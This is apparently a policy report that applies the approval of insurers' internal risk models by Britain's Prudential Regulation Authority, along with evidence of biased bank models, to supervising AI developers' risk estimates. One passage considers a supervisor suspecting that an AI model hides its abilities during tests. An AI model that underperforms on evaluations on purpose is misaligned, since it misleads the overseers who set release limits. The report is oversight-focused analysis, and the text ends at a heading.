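Both developers found in their tests that one in 200 attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded. B entered this 0.5% directly, which assumes that each group tries only once. A assumed that a group would try about 140 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50%. The developers' results differ only because they made different assumptions about how persistent attackers would be.

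Averaging the two estimates would have given about 1 in 2,000 and hidden the reason they differ. Persistence, the number of times an attacker tries, depends on the attacker, so the supervisor can set a range for it, say 20 to 500 tries. With B's other inputs, that range gives an annual probability between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 550, so B would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 anywhere in the range.

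B may answer that it closes an account after three failed tries. A group with one account would then have a 1.5% chance of getting through, and B's estimate would rise only to about 3 in 100,000. But a group that opened ten accounts would have 30 tries and a 14% chance, which gives an annual probability of about 1 in 3,600. B meets the limit only if it stops each group within ten tries.

The supervisor could test this by hiring testers to behave like a determined group for a month, opening new accounts whenever B closed the old ones. If B consistently stopped them within ten tries, the supervisor should accept a figure outside its range, as the PRA did for some insurers. The testers should also check whether the tries are independent, because one attacker's successful method may work for everyone who copies it.

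### Few developers and different products

The PRA had 19 approved models to compare at the start, and an AI supervisor might have only a handful. Comparing so few could help the supervisor decide what to ask, but it couldn't establish what is normal. If two developers report a risk of about 1 in 100,000 and a third reports 1 in 1,000, the supervisor can't tell from the numbers whether the third has made a mistake or is the only one to have noticed a real danger.

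Estimates can also differ because the products do. If one developer offers its AI model only through its own service and another publishes its model's weights, attackers can remove the second model's safeguards altogether. Their chance of getting past those safeguards is then close to 100%, and comparing that figure with the first developer's does not show whether either is correct. The supervisor could still compare the two developers' assumptions about attackers and damage.

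### Secret evidence

In the power grid case, the supervisor could not tell B what A had assumed without revealing a competitor's confidential work. With its own range of estimates for how persistent attackers would be, it could ask B the same question and reveal nothing about A. This is a practical reason for a supervisor to build its own risk model even if the developers' models are better.

The supervisor may also hold intelligence about attackers that it can't share widely. If it based its yardstick on that intelligence, the developer couldn't see the evidence behind it. The PRA learned of its own mistakes from insurers, and the supervisor would lose that chance. Showing the evidence to a few vetted employees of the developer would partly solve this, provided they were allowed to dispute the yardstick as well as read the evidence.

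### Staff and time

To challenge a risk model, a supervisor needs staff with the skills to build one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had eighty actuaries by 2018, according to its *Response to Treasury Committee inquiry into Solvency 2* (2018). Most of them, and about half of the PRA's insurance staff, had worked in the industry. The PRA had approved 23 models and 26 major model changes, and took just under four months on average to reach a decision.

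A four-month review like the PRA's is too slow for AI, because it could be out of date by the time it ended. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for AI based on bank capital rules, cautions that AI capabilities develop in cycles of weeks to quarters, whereas credit cycles last years. A supervisor could save some time by reviewing the assumptions about attackers and damage on a regular schedule and, before each release, examining only what had changed in the product.

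An AI supervisor would still need specialists in AI, security and biology, and many of them would have to come from the developers it supervised. The PRA accepted a similar dependence: it had exchanged staff with insurers and related firms more than forty times since 2013, with procedures for conflicts of interest. An AI supervisor could at least keep a developer's recent employees from working on that developer's application.

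### Errors that everyone shares

If A had also assumed a single try, both developers would have reported 1 in 100,000. Their agreement would have looked reassuring, and only the supervisor's own range would have exposed the error. But the supervisor can make the same errors as the developers, for example if its risk model relies on the same flawed test of AI ability. It should therefore base some of its ranges on other evidence, such as incident records or trials with people.

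Consulting different experts gives the supervisor only limited protection against errors in the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues think the proper use and limits of expert estimates for frontier AI have not been studied enough, so a second panel may repeat the first one's mistakes.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* raises a more basic objection to its own proposal. A bank's capital appears in accounts that an auditor can check, but AI capability has no equivalent. Ratios and buffers borrowed from finance could give "the appearance of rigour" and so false assurance. The paper therefore proposes testing its measures in pilot exercises that could prove them wrong.

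A supervisor could take the same precaution with its yardsticks. Before using them in any decision, it could spend a year using them to predict things it could later measure, such as how many tries testers need to get past a new AI model's safeguards. If too many results fell outside the predicted ranges, the supervisor should widen the ranges before using them to challenge anyone else's estimates.

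## Approval, conditions, fallback rules and later changes

After questioning a model, the supervisor has to decide whether the insurer may use it. Until the end of 2024, the PRA could only accept a model in full or reject it. It can now also permit a flawed model on conditions. An insurer without permission uses the standard formula, so a refusal doesn't put it out of business. (The applications to AI below are inferences unless a source is named, and the figures in worked examples are illustrative.)

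### From first contact to decision

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II internal models* (2024) is the statement of policy that governs British approvals. Most of the procedure already appeared in the draft, *Solvency II internal models* (2023), and the PRA explains what it changed after consulting insurers in *PS2/24* (2024). The procedure has five stages:

1. Pre-application. The insurer contacts the PRA as early as possible, and the two may agree on a preliminary review if the model is complex. The insurer should complete a full cycle of validation first, because the PRA's feedback is no substitute for the insurer's own tests.
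2. Application. The insurer describes the model, its main assumptions and its weaknesses, with a plan for fixing them. It adds its latest validation report and its policy for future changes. It also calculates its SCR with both the model and the standard formula, broken down by risk. The board approves the application, and the insurer confirms that it has not knowingly left out any relevant fact.
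3. Completeness check. The PRA tells the insurer whether anything is missing, and may stop work until the insurer supplies it.
4. Assessment. If the PRA is unlikely to permit the model as it stands, it may tell the insurer which adjustments or conditions would help. The insurer can withdraw at any time before the decision.
5. Decision. The PRA grants permission, with or without conditions, or refuses and gives its reasons. If it sets conditions, it explains what the insurer must do to have them removed.

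The PRA aims to decide within six months of receiving a complete application, which used to be a legal deadline. Four respondents to the consultation feared that the draft's softer wording would lead to longer reviews, so the PRA added a promise of "reasonable efforts", but said it could not legally bind itself to a deadline.

The six months exclude any pre-application review, whose length depends on how much work the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) thinks the model needs. A poor application can also delay approval. For banks' credit-risk models, the PRA treats an application resubmitted after feedback as a new one, according to its *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) model permissions*.

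An AI developer could submit much the same documents as an insurer. Instead of the standard formula calculation, it would describe the safeguards that the capability thresholds would require, so that the supervisor could see what the developer stood to gain from approval. An insurer also has to state how long it has used the model in its decisions. A similar rule would make a developer use its risk model for a few releases before applying, giving the supervisor a record to examine.

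### Permitting a flawed model

The PRA calls a tolerable flaw a "residual model limitation", meaning an aspect of the model that breaks a rule in at least some circumstances, but not seriously. The PRA considers such flaws together as well as separately, since several small ones can add up to a serious breach. The 2023 draft gives two examples: an insurer may lack data that nobody has, or it may use a simple method that works only while its exposure to a risk stays below some limit.

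There are three ways to deal with such a flaw:

| Measure | Who sets it | Effect | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model limitation adjustment | The insurer, inside its model | Raises the SCR | £20 million for a newly bought business that the model does not yet cover |
| Residual capital add-on | The PRA, outside the model | Raises the SCR | £30 million because data on a new type of loan are scarce |
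| Requirement safeguard | The PRA | Limits the insurer's business or its use of the model | A cap of £500 million on holdings of those loans |

An add-on can also vary with the risk. If the PRA set it at 10% of the loan holdings, it would rise from £30 million to £45 million as those holdings grew from £300 million to £450 million.

The PRA expects all these measures to be temporary, and the insurer must make reasonable efforts to fix the flaw. One respondent asked why a limitation had to be temporary if the extra capital was enough. The PRA replied that some limitations may last longer than others, but the insurer should still have a plan. If the flaw becomes serious, the PRA can impose a larger add-on or remove the faulty part of the model from the permission.

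Twelve respondents wanted adjustments that lower the SCR as well. For example, an insurer might buy reinsurance just before the end of its financial year, too late to include it in the model. The PRA accepted that such adjustments could be appropriate in rare cases, but not in this one, because it thought an insurer should not benefit from a change that had not yet gone through the usual checks.

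The same asymmetry would suit AI. A developer that discovered a new way around its safeguards would have to raise its risk estimate at once, but if it built a better safeguard, it could lower the estimate only after independent testers had tried to defeat the safeguard.

### For and against conditional approval

The PRA's main argument for conditional approval is that the old system, though it protected policyholders, took up more of insurers' and supervisors' time than necessary. The old rule also made it hard to model anything new. An insurer could not show that its model of a new type of loan met the data standards until it had enough data, which could take many years. It can now get approval subject to a cap on its holdings of those loans, and improve the model as data accumulate.

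The case for the stricter rule is that it gives an insurer a strong reason to finish its model. One respondent called British model approval one of the most respected systems of its kind in the world and warned that approving many substandard models would undermine it. Another feared that insurers would use conditions to avoid technical discussions with the PRA. Both concerns depend on how often the PRA uses conditions, which it declined to predict.

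The PRA answered that safeguards "by definition" can't lower standards, because it uses them only to ensure compliance or reduce the effects of a breach. This is unconvincing, because an add-on makes up for a flaw only if it is at least as large as the error the flaw causes. The PRA therefore needs a reasonable upper bound on that error, which is easier to find for a small holding of loans than for a method used throughout the model.

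Outsiders will have little evidence on this question until 2027, when the PRA plans to publish a summary of how it has used safeguards. The PRA dropped a proposal to make insurers disclose residual add-ons separately after they objected. The PRA argued that disclosure could reveal confidential features of insurers' models and unsettle their share prices.

That argument is weaker for AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company. An anonymous summary would also be nearly impossible, because there are only a few developers. A supervisor should probably publish each condition and the reason for it, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

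### Why a refusal needs a fallback

The PRA grants permission by modifying its own rules, using a power in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to the published statement quoted by Insurance Business. An internal model is therefore an exception to the default standard formula. An insurer whose first application fails continues to use the formula. If the PRA refuses a later change to an approved model, the insurer keeps using the approved version.

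Suppose the standard formula gives an insurer an SCR of £1,000 million and its own model gives £800 million. If the regulator refuses the model, the insurer must hold another £200 million, which costs about £16 million a year at an 8% cost of capital. That gives the insurer a good reason to improve the model, but it can keep selling policies if it has the capital.

Without a fallback rule, the PRA would have to choose between accepting a doubtful model and closing the insurer. Closing it would harm the policyholders the PRA is meant to protect, so a threat to refuse the model would not be credible, and the insurer could reasonably expect the PRA to approve it.

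The fallback has to be ready in advance. If the insurer had only £900 million of own funds, it would meet the SCR from its own model but fall £100 million short of the SCR from the formula. The PRA therefore expects insurers with approved models to remain able to calculate the SCR with the formula. Under the 2023 draft, insurers that apply for a major change should also plan for a refusal.

A fallback does not help if it is less cautious than the flawed model. Suppose an insurer has an unusual exposure to earthquakes. The standard formula gives it an SCR of £600 million, while its own flawed model gives £850 million and needs an add-on of £50 million. Refusing the model would lower the insurer's requirement from £900 million to £600 million. The PRA therefore considers whether conditional permission would produce a better outcome than the formula. If the formula clearly does not fit an insurer,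 the PRA can require the insurer to replace some of the formula's parameters or develop an internal model.

Withdrawing permission is harder than refusing it, because by then the insurer has organised its business around the model. The PRA expects to revoke permissions only in exceptional circumstances, after trying narrower measures. For example, it could remove a faulty part, such as the model of one risk, and have the insurer use the formula for that part.

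### Capability thresholds as the fallback

For AI, the fallback could be a set of capability thresholds that apply to every developer without an approved risk model. For example, the rule might limit an AI model to vetted users once it can complete the 32-step simulated attack in Anterola and colleagues' proposal. A developer with an approved risk model could release the same AI model more widely if the estimated risk was below the limit.

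If the fallback allowed developers to release almost anything, few would apply for approval. If it banned release altogether, a refusal might cost a developer billions of dollars, and the supervisor would face the pressure to approve that a fallback is supposed to relieve. Release to vetted users is a reasonable compromise for many models, since the developer earns some revenue while it improves its case for approval.

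A developer should not be able to escape a high estimate by withdrawing its application. Suppose a model is below every capability threshold, but the developer calculates a risk above the limit because hundreds of millions of people will use the model. As in the earthquake case, the fallback would be less cautious than the estimate. The supervisor should apply the stricter of the two until the developer shows that its first estimate was wrong.

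The thresholds also have to exist before the supervisor can refuse anything. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a common threshold for biological weapons. A supervisor that rejected a developer's estimate of biological risk would therefore have no agreed rule to apply instead, so it should have at least a crude, cautious rule in place before it accepts applications.

### Conditions for an AI developer

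The most obvious counterpart of a capital add-on is a safety margin. Suppose a developer estimates an annual risk of 1 in 40,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000, but has not tested how much its current AI model helps novices in a laboratory. Assume also that the risk rises in proportion to this effect. If the true effect could be three times what the developer assumed, the supervisor would raise the estimate to about 1 in 13,000, and the developer would still pass. If it could be ten times as large, the supervisor would raise the estimate to 1 in 4,000, and the developer would fail.

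A margin protects people less well than capital does. An insurer's extra £30 million is available to pay claims if the model is wrong. If a developer passes with a margin, its product is unchanged and could do as much harm as before.

Restricted release is therefore often the better condition, because it reduces the risk itself. It resembles the PRA's cap on holdings of a new asset. For example, a developer's estimate may assume that its staff investigate every suspicious account within a day. If they can investigate 500 accounts a day, the assumption holds only while the system flags no more than 500 a day. The permission could limit the number of users until the developer hires more investigators.

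Both kinds of condition suit flaws with a limited effect. A supervisor that suspects an AI model is hiding its abilities during tests can't tell how large a margin would be enough. That flaw could affect most of the estimate, so the supervisor should refuse permission and apply the fallback. It would need to apply the fallback cautiously, since the same tests may determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

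Conditions are also of little use if the developer can't carry them out later, as with published weights. The all-or-nothing rule that Britain abandoned therefore still makes sense for open-weight releases.

### Major and minor changes

The application includes a policy for changing the model, and the permission covers that policy. Major changes need new permission. The insurer can make minor changes itself and reports them every quarter. It also needs permission to change the policy, except for administrative details such as job titles, because otherwise it could reclassify a major change as minor.

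Most insurers call a change major if it moves the total SCR by more than a stated percentage. The Prudential Regulation Authority prefers policies that also set triggers for individual risks, since a large change to one risk may have little effect on the total. It also wants some triggers that do not depend on size, such as a fundamental change of method or a new key expert judgement.

The PRA suggests adding up the sizes of small model changes, whether they raise or lower the SCR, unless the insurer can justify offsetting them. Suppose the trigger is 10% and an insurer makes three changes in a year, which raise its SCR by 3%, lower it by 4% and raise it by 4%. The net increase is about 3%, but the sizes add up to 11%, so the third change triggers an application. The stricter count is sensible because the model now differs from the approved one in three places, even though the result is similar.

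The count returns to zero at the end of each annual cycle, or when the insurer applies for a major change and the PRA grants it. If the cycle ended after the second change, the third would count as only 4% and the insurer would not have to apply. An insurer could cut its SCR by 9% every year without reaching the trigger. After five years, its SCR would be 38% lower (1 − 0.91⁵), although the PRA had never approved a change. The PRA encourages insurers to discuss the accumulated changes with it before the count restarts, but it also needs a way to detect a slow decline in the SCR.

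### Ongoing review and drift

The PRA's ongoing review of approved models has four strands, each with a plausible counterpart for AI:

| Strand | What the PRA does | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic exercises | Examines the same risk at many insurers | Examine every developer's assumptions about one type of attack |
| Analysis of change | Reviews each insurer's annual explanation of why its SCR moved | Review why each risk estimate moved |
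| Continuing compliance | Considers the insurer's annual attestation and its plans to correct faults found in validation | Require a named executive to attest that the risk model still meets the standards |
| Monitoring of safeguards | Checks progress on known flaws, then tightens, relaxes or removes conditions | Reconsider user limits after each new trial |

The PRA can impose new safeguards as a result of this review, even if the insurer has not applied for anything.

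Model drift occurs when a model's capital figure gradually departs from the risk it should reflect. To detect it, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses ratios to compare the model's solvency capital requirement (SCR) with other measures, including the standard formula, premiums and expected liabilities. According to an earlier version of its guidance, *Monitoring model drift*, the PRA calculated these ratios when it approved a model and reset them after a change to the model.

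Suppose that at approval, an insurer's SCR is £800 million under its model and £1,000 million under the standard formula, a ratio of 80%. Three years later the figures are £750 million and £1,100 million, so the ratio is 68%. The insurer's risk has fallen by about 6% as measured by the model but risen by 10% as measured by the formula. If the ratio had stayed at 80%, the SCR would be £880 million, £130 million more than the model's figure.

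This does not prove that the model now understates risk. The insurer may have bought reinsurance that the formula only partly takes into account, or grown in a type of business where the formula overstates risk. But a run of minor model changes that all lowered the SCR would produce the same ratio. The PRA can look for such a run in the quarterly reports and ask the insurer to justify it.

Resetting the baseline ratio can also hide drift. If the PRA made 68% the new baseline after approving a change, a further fall to 60% would look modest, even though the ratio would have fallen 20 percentage points since the original approval. An AI supervisor that used ratios should keep the original baseline as well as the latest one.

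The PRA also collects the models' detailed results. In its draft guidance of July 2026, it asks insurers to report correlation factors and selected percentiles of their probability distributions every year on standard templates. These figures could reveal changes that don't show up in the total. For example, an insurer's one-in-ten storm loss might stay the same while its one-in-200 loss fell by a quarter, which would suggest a new assumption about extreme storms.

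The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Consultation* (2026) proposed exempting the syndicates that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's from this reporting, starting on 31 December 2026, because the regulator can get the information elsewhere.

An AI supervisor could compare a developer's risk estimate with simple measures such as test scores, user numbers and recorded incidents. Suppose the estimate was 1 in 50,000 a year at approval, when the developer's best model completed 20% of a set of simulated attacks. A year later, its new model completes 60%, but the estimate has fallen to 1 in 60,000. If risk rose in proportion to the success rate, it would now be about 1 in 17,000. The developer is therefore assuming that something else, presumably better safeguards, has cut the risk by a factor of 3.6, and the supervisor could ask for evidence of that reduction.

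### Four models in seven weeks

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model release in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release about 15 models in the six months the PRA allows itself for one decision. The PRA also intends to consider only one application for model changes per insurer per year, though each can contain several changes.

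A supervisor clearly could not approve every AI model separately at that speed. Insurance supervisors approve an insurer's method of calculation rather than each result, so the insurer can sell more policies and recalculate its SCR without new approval. An AI supervisor could likewise approve a risk model for a stated range of test scores, safeguards and forms of release. The developer would run the approved calculation before each release and send the supervisor the result.

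Some changes should require new approval whatever the risk estimate, including publishing the weights, removing a safeguard, giving the model control of new kinds of equipment, or finding an ability that no scenario in the risk model covers. The supervisor should also reopen the approval if an outside event, such as theft of the weights, undermines a main assumption.

For smaller changes, the supervisor could adapt the PRA's accumulation rule. Since AI risk estimates can change by large factors, it makes more sense to multiply the changes than to add percentages. A halving would count as a factor of two, just like a doubling, so that improvements and deteriorations did not cancel out. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the developer needs new approval when the accumulated change exceeds a factor of three:

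| AI model | Change in the estimate | Annual risk | Accumulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at approval | None | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Release 1 | × 1.2 | 1 in 83,000 | 1.2 |
| Release 2 | × 1.5 | 1 in 56,000 | 1.8 |
| Release 3 | × 1.3 | 1 in 43,000 | 2.3 |
| Release 4 | × 1.6 | 1 in 27,000 | 3.7 |

All four releases are below the limit, and no single change looks large. But by the fourth, the developer is applying the risk model to a product much more dangerous than the one the supervisor had in mind. The developer would need new approval to release the fourth model widely. Until then, it could offer that model under the fallback rules, perhaps to vetted users, and continue to sell the first three.

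Some new models are cheaper versions of existing ones, and might need no new risk estimate if they score lower than those models on every relevant test. The supervisor should still check the price, because a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money.

Even with this rule, a six-month review would be too slow. If a developer made four releases every seven weeks, and each set of four reached the trigger, it would need new approval every seven weeks. Nearly four applications would fall due before the supervisor had decided the first. The supervisor could combine them, as the PRA combines changes, but its decision would still concern models the developer had already replaced.

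A higher trigger would mean fewer reviews. If the supervisor allowed a tenfold change, a developer at this pace would reach it after about seven releases, or 12 weeks. However, the supervisor would then be relying on the approved risk model under conditions further from those in which it was tested.

It seems safer to keep the trigger low and accept that the newest models will usually be under the fallback rules. Approved risk estimates would then matter mainly for models that are a few months old, while supervision of the newest models would rely mostly on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommended something close to this for a different reason, the unreliability of risk estimates. A supervisor would therefore have to design the fallback rules at least as carefully as the approval procedure.

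The accumulation rule has a weakness, because the developer calculates the changes that determine whether it needs new approval. It could keep the total at 2.9 by making a slightly generous assumption about a safeguard. At least one trigger should therefore depend on something outsiders can measure, such as the share of simulated attacks the new model completes in a test the supervisor runs.

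## Incentives to understate risk and their effect on approved models

An insurer needs less capital when its approved model gives a low result, and it also runs and updates that model. It does not have to lie to get a lower figure. Many assumptions have several defensible values, and the insurer can keep choosing the convenient one. The best evidence that financial firms do this comes from banks, whose loans default often enough for researchers to check the estimates. (The applications to AI below are inferences unless a source is named, and the figures in worked examples are illustrative.)

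### German banks and their approved models

Basel II, a set of international banking rules introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against loans. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The lower the probability a bank reports, the less capital it must hold.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany's introduction of model-based capital regulation, which 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. The banks also reported default probabilities for portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

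In some cases, two banks estimated the risk of the same company in the same year, but only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The loans with low risk estimates were no safer. Companies defaulted more often than the banks' approved models had estimated, while estimates that did not affect capital had no such bias. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans with low estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If the rules had used actual default rates, the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher, but this figure is rough and covers a period that included a recession. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company gives stronger evidence, because a recession would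 affect both estimates.

The underestimates were largest where the bank had most to gain, for example because it was short of capital. But the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing figures, since a company's estimated default probability did not change significantly when its loan moved to an approved model. The problem was worse for new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it.

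The approval procedure included safeguards that an AI supervisor might copy. Banks had to show that they had used each model internally for at least three years and validate it annually after approval. Supervisors delayed approval of models that performed badly. Since the models became less accurate once they determined capital requirements, a good record before approval is weak evidence of how a model will perform afterwards. An AI supervisor should therefore concentrate its checks on estimates for products that the developer released after approval.

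### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

Several banks often share a large American loan, and each estimates the borrower's probability of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across a portfolio, the reported risk differed by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty. For a typical loan, that difference could change the risk-weighted amount, on which the capital requirement is based, by 33%.

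Two findings count against the idea that poorly capitalised banks are simply more optimistic. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as their attitude to risk. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates were also a worse guide to the interest rates they charged, which optimism alone would not explain.

The bias was stronger for loans to privately owned companies, about which outsiders know less. It was also stronger for riskier borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found the largest underestimates for the safest ones. Both papers attribute their result to how required capital rises with the default probability under the rules, steeply at first and then more slowly. A small cut in the estimate therefore saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, while a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. Because this explanation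 fits opposite results, it is weak evidence of a motive, and the link to banks' capital is more persuasive.

### The output floor

Basel III, the next version of the rules, kept the banks' models but set an output floor. Under it, the models cannot lower a bank's capital requirement below a fixed percentage of the result of the standard calculation.

Suppose the floor is 70% of the standard calculation, which gives €1,000 million. A bank whose model gives €800 million can use that figure, but a bank whose model gives €500 million must hold €700 million. Behn and colleagues think their findings support such limits.

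The floor limits the damage from a biased model without requiring the supervisor to prove the bias. It doesn't remove the bias, because a bank that needs €900 million of capital can still report €700 million. It also penalises a bank that needs only €500 million, giving it a reason to replace its safest loans with riskier ones that pay more interest.

Banks' models may be getting more consistent. The European Banking Authority reported that differences in credit risk results were stable over the year and had narrowed for some asset types over the longer run (*The EBA Publishes Its Annual Assessment Of Banks' Internal Approaches*, Mondo Visione, 2025). But banks' risk estimates could become more similar and still all be too low.

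### Insurers' optimism about future profits

In January 2026, two heads of insurance supervision at the PRA warned insurers' chief executives in a letter, *Insurance Supervision*, that some firms' models assume much better underwriting results than the firms have achieved in the past (Truran and Khan, 2026). Those firms' SCRs could be too low, and the risk grows as competition pushes prices down. The PRA planned to question the firms with the largest gaps between assumed and actual profits, and to consider further action where a firm could not justify its assumptions.

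The problem persisted after the PRA raised it in earlier letters. But this letter does not give the number of firms involved or the amount of missing capital, so it is not evidence that most models are biased.

Assumed profits matter because some models subtract them from the SCR. Suppose an insurer expects to earn €10 million from next year's policies but would lose €15 million on them in a one-in-200 year. One method sets the SCR at the €15 million loss. Another does not subtract the expected profit and sets the SCR at €25 million, the difference between the expected result and the one-in-200 result.

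Under the first method, each extra €1 million of assumed profit lowers the SCR by €1 million if the spread of outcomes stays the same. If the insurer's record supports a profit of only €2 million, its one-in-200 loss is €23 million, and its model understates the SCR by €8 million. If it assumed a profit of €30 million, its SCR would be minus €5 million.

EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) covers 75 insurers from 2016 to 2020. Two of them reported negative capital requirements for premium risk, the risk that the coming year's policies cost more than expected. When EIOPA removed expected profits from every insurer's result, the negative figures disappeared and results varied less between insurers. EIOPA concluded that insurers that count future profits have a competitive advantage over those that do not. Supervisors had approved the models, so a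 permitted choice of method could lower an insurer's capital requirement as much as a mistake could.

### How far insurers' models differ

In the same study, 90% of the results for non-life underwriting risk as a whole were between 9% and 28.9% of premiums and reserves. Much of that range is legitimate, because a motor insurer and an earthquake insurer need different amounts of capital. But EIOPA found that insurers with similar distributions of profit and loss could also hold very different amounts of capital.

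The table shows the median capital requirement in 2020 under the internal models and the standard formula. It gives the requirement for premium risk as a percentage of premiums, and for reserve risk, the danger that past claims cost more than the insurer has set aside, as a percentage of reserves.

| Type of business | Premium risk: models | Premium risk: formula | Reserve risk: models | Reserve risk: formula |
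|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor liability | 20.1% | 30% | 17.4% | 27% |
| Other motor | 13.2% | 24% | 33.0% | 24% |
| Fire and property | 19.8% | 24% | 31.6% | 30% |
| General liability | 29.6% | 42% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Credit and suretyship | 72.4% | 36% | 70.9% | 57% |

The models gave a lower figure than the formula in six of the ten comparisons and a higher one in four. The four higher figures suggest that insurers can't push every result down. The six lower figures don't prove bias, because insurers whose business is safer than the formula assumes have the most to gain from building a model.

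EIOPA found no general drift towards lower capital requirements. The median requirement from the models stayed between 12.7% and 14% of premiums and reserves over the five years. However, the requirements could already have been too low when supervisors approved the models.

Investments are easier to compare, since the risk of a given bond does not depend on who owns it. EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) therefore compared models mainly on the same benchmark portfolios. In its next published results, using end-2024 data, EIOPA (2026) found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some outputs from 22 insurers. It attributed only part of this dispersion to known features of the models and businesses.

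Dispersion shows that some of the models must be wrong, but not that the models with low estimates are biased. One-in-200 losses are too rare to reveal whether they are, so insurers' models could be as biased as the German banks' without anyone being able to measure it. Insurers have a similar incentive to understate risk, and the PRA's warning suggests that some respond to it.

### The case for internal models

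Insurance Europe's *Internal models* (2018) makes the case for internal models on behalf of seven large reinsurers, most of which use them. Its main argument is that a uniform formula is wrong for many firms. Motor insurance results have varied much more in Britain than in Germany, but the standard formula treats both alike.

For premium and reserve risk, the formula sets the capital requirement at three times the standard deviation of results. It uses a standard deviation of 10% of premiums for motor liability insurance, so an insurer with €100 million of premiums needs €30 million before any adjustment for reinsurance. Suppose two insurers have that level of premiums, but the true standard deviation is 14% for one, in Britain, and 6% for the other, in Germany. The British insurer would need €42 million and the German one €18 million, so the formula would require €12 million too little from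 the British insurer and €12 million too much from the German one.

This is a strong argument for models, but making them optional creates a problem. The German insurer would apply for approval and the British one would keep the formula. Their combined capital would fall from €60 million to €48 million with no change in risk, even if the German model were perfect.

A second advantage is that an internal model can make its assumptions explicit. For example, a severe pandemic could raise life insurance claims and push down share prices. An internal model can specify how far prices fall for a given number of deaths, and a supervisor can dispute that figure. The standard formula offers only a correlation between two broad categories of risk, and Insurance Europe considers such a correlation impossible to debate usefully. Insurance Europe adds that correlations often understate the chance of extreme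 losses occurring together.

The reinsurers also argue that building a model improves risk management, because staff have to examine each risk and directors have to understand the result. The formula can worsen it by encouraging an insurer to hold capital in the currency of its accounts, even when its claims will be in another currency.

According to Insurance Europe, bank models failed in the 2008 crisis partly because banks treated them as tools for calculating regulatory capital and did not use them properly in decisions. The evidence from German banks weakens this explanation, since they had to use their models internally before approval and their estimates were still too low. The defence of internal models shows that replacing them with a formula would create other errors, but approved models could still be biased.

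### What an AI developer would gain

An insurer with a high risk estimate has to hold some extra capital, but an AI developer with one might have to delay or restrict a launch just as competitors are releasing their own models.

Suppose releasing a model now rather than in three months would earn a developer an extra $500 million, but would add a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But a developer with only $20 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $200 million and it gains by releasing early. If its risk limit is 1 in 10,000, it also gains by reporting a risk far below 1%.

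The structure of AI risk estimates makes it easier to understate risk. Suppose an estimate is the product of six inputs, and experts consider half the central value plausible for each. A developer that chose the lower value every time would cut the estimate by a factor of 64, although a supervisor might accept each choice on its own. The supervisor should therefore require a second calculation with every input at its central value, and ask the developer to justify the difference between the two results.

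### Floors and outside estimates

Increasing every developer's risk estimate by a fixed factor to correct for bias penalizes those who report honestly. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and two developers each pose a true risk of 1 in 30,000, but one reports that figure and the other reports 1 in a million. If the supervisor multiplies both estimates by five, the honest developer fails at 1 in 6,000 and the other passes at 1 in 200,000.

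A floor on risk estimates would work better. The supervisor could make a crude estimate for each type of AI model, say 1 in 2,000, and let developers claim at most a tenfold reduction from their own analysis. No developer could then claim a risk below 1 in 20,000, however favorable its assumptions. As with banks, this would give no credit for unusually good safeguards, but the supervisor could allow a lower figure if outsiders had tested them.

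Outside estimates of individual inputs would directly reduce the developer's discretion. The German study offers some support for this, since the bias was smaller for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the two figures. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the American finding that bias was worse for private companies.

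The outsiders would have to make their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. An AI supervisor could collect sealed estimates from several groups and pay the groups itself, so that none depended on the developer for future work.

### Penalties for misstatement

Plosser and Santos note that banks faced no specified penalty when their models performed badly. They cite the economic argument that a firm will report honestly only if the expected punishment for misreporting exceeds the cost of telling the truth. If a developer gains $500 million from a false estimate and the supervisor has a 10% chance of discovering it, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the developer.

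Whether a catastrophe occurs is a poor basis for fining a developer that understated the risk. Even if the estimate was a hundred times too low, a catastrophe usually won't occur in a given year, and if one does, the developer may have no money left to pay the fine. A large fine for any estimate that proved wrong could also discourage developers from looking for mistakes in their old estimates.

It would be better to penalise conduct the supervisor can prove, such as withholding a test result, deleting a draft or misreporting how many accounts got past a safeguard. These penalties would protect the evidence behind an estimate, but they would do little about a developer that disclosed everything and chose the most favourable reading of it.

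### Liability insurance

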